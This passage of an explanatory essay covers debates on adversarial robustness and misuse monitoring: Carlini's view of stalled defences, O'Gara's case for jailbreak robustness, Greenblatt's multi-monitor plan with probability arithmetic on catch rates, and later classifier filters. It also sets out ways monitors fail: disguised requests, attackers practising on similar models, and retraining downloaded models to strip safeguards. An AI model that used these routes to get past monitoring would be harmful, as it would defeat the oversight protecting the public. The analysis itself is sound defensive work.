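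Carlini's talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives a reason to expect slow progress. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on small changes to images, yet the best defences had plateaued. Carlini can usually tell within two days whether a new defence for images works, but knew of nobody who could do the same for language models. Carlini advised choosing safety problems that don't require solving adversarial attacks, which is close to what Gleave and McLean recommended.

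### Can monitoring replace robustness against misuse?

Aidan O'Gara gave a different reason to work on robustness. Even if alignment doesn't need it, malicious people could use a jailbroken model to make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. O'Gara pointed out that attacks still worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of the time, and argued that more realistic threat models could lead to better defences. But O'Gara thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the work of safety-focused researchers.

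Greenblatt's answer became *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It proposes removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity. Several different monitoring models would check each conversation, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The developer would cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the police.

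The plan relies on the number of questions an attacker has to ask. Suppose that making a weapon takes 100 requests and the monitors catch each with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Each monitor can therefore be quite easy to fool, provided that it is hard to fool all of them every time.

That result depends heavily on the attacker needing 100 requests. If ten good answers were enough, the monitors would catch the attacker only 40% of the time, and they would have to detect about 40% of requests to restore the 99.4% catch rate. Greenblatt acknowledges that some attackers might need only 1 to 30 answers. The calculation also assumes that each request gives the monitors an independent chance of detection. If one attacker in ten could disguise requests in a way that always evaded every monitor, the plan could never catch more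 than 90% of attackers.

The risk also grows with the number of attackers. With 200 independent attackers, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped detection, even if each had the original 99.4% chance of being caught. Greenblatt proposes responding as cases appear. If the police had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the model, the developer would withdraw the service or greatly strengthen its monitoring. This gives the developer a chance to correct its defences, as long as the first few attackers fail.

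A developer can tolerate more missed requests for cybercrime than for biological weapons. Greenblatt suggests that keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, at about $1,000 of damage per request. Missing a few hundred would be tolerable, and the developer could tighten its checks when losses rose. For biological weapons, a few hundred missed requests from one group could be enough for a catastrophe, so the case for more robust monitors is much stronger.

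Neither approach protects a model that anyone can download. Users who run it on their own computers can remove the monitors and retrain it to answer forbidden questions, so the developer has to decide before release whether its abilities are too dangerous.

Anthropic's later filters combine elements of both positions. The computing they need has fallen sharply, which supports O'Gara's view that progress was possible. But they work from outside the model and cover only a narrow set of subjects, as Greenblatt proposed. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two kinds of detector worked better partly because the two made different mistakes. Testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness. An attacker banned after the first flagged request would need many false identities to make that many attempts, unless they could practise on a similar model elsewhere. Banning users therefore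 makes a moderately robust filter much more effective, and a better filter catches attackers sooner.
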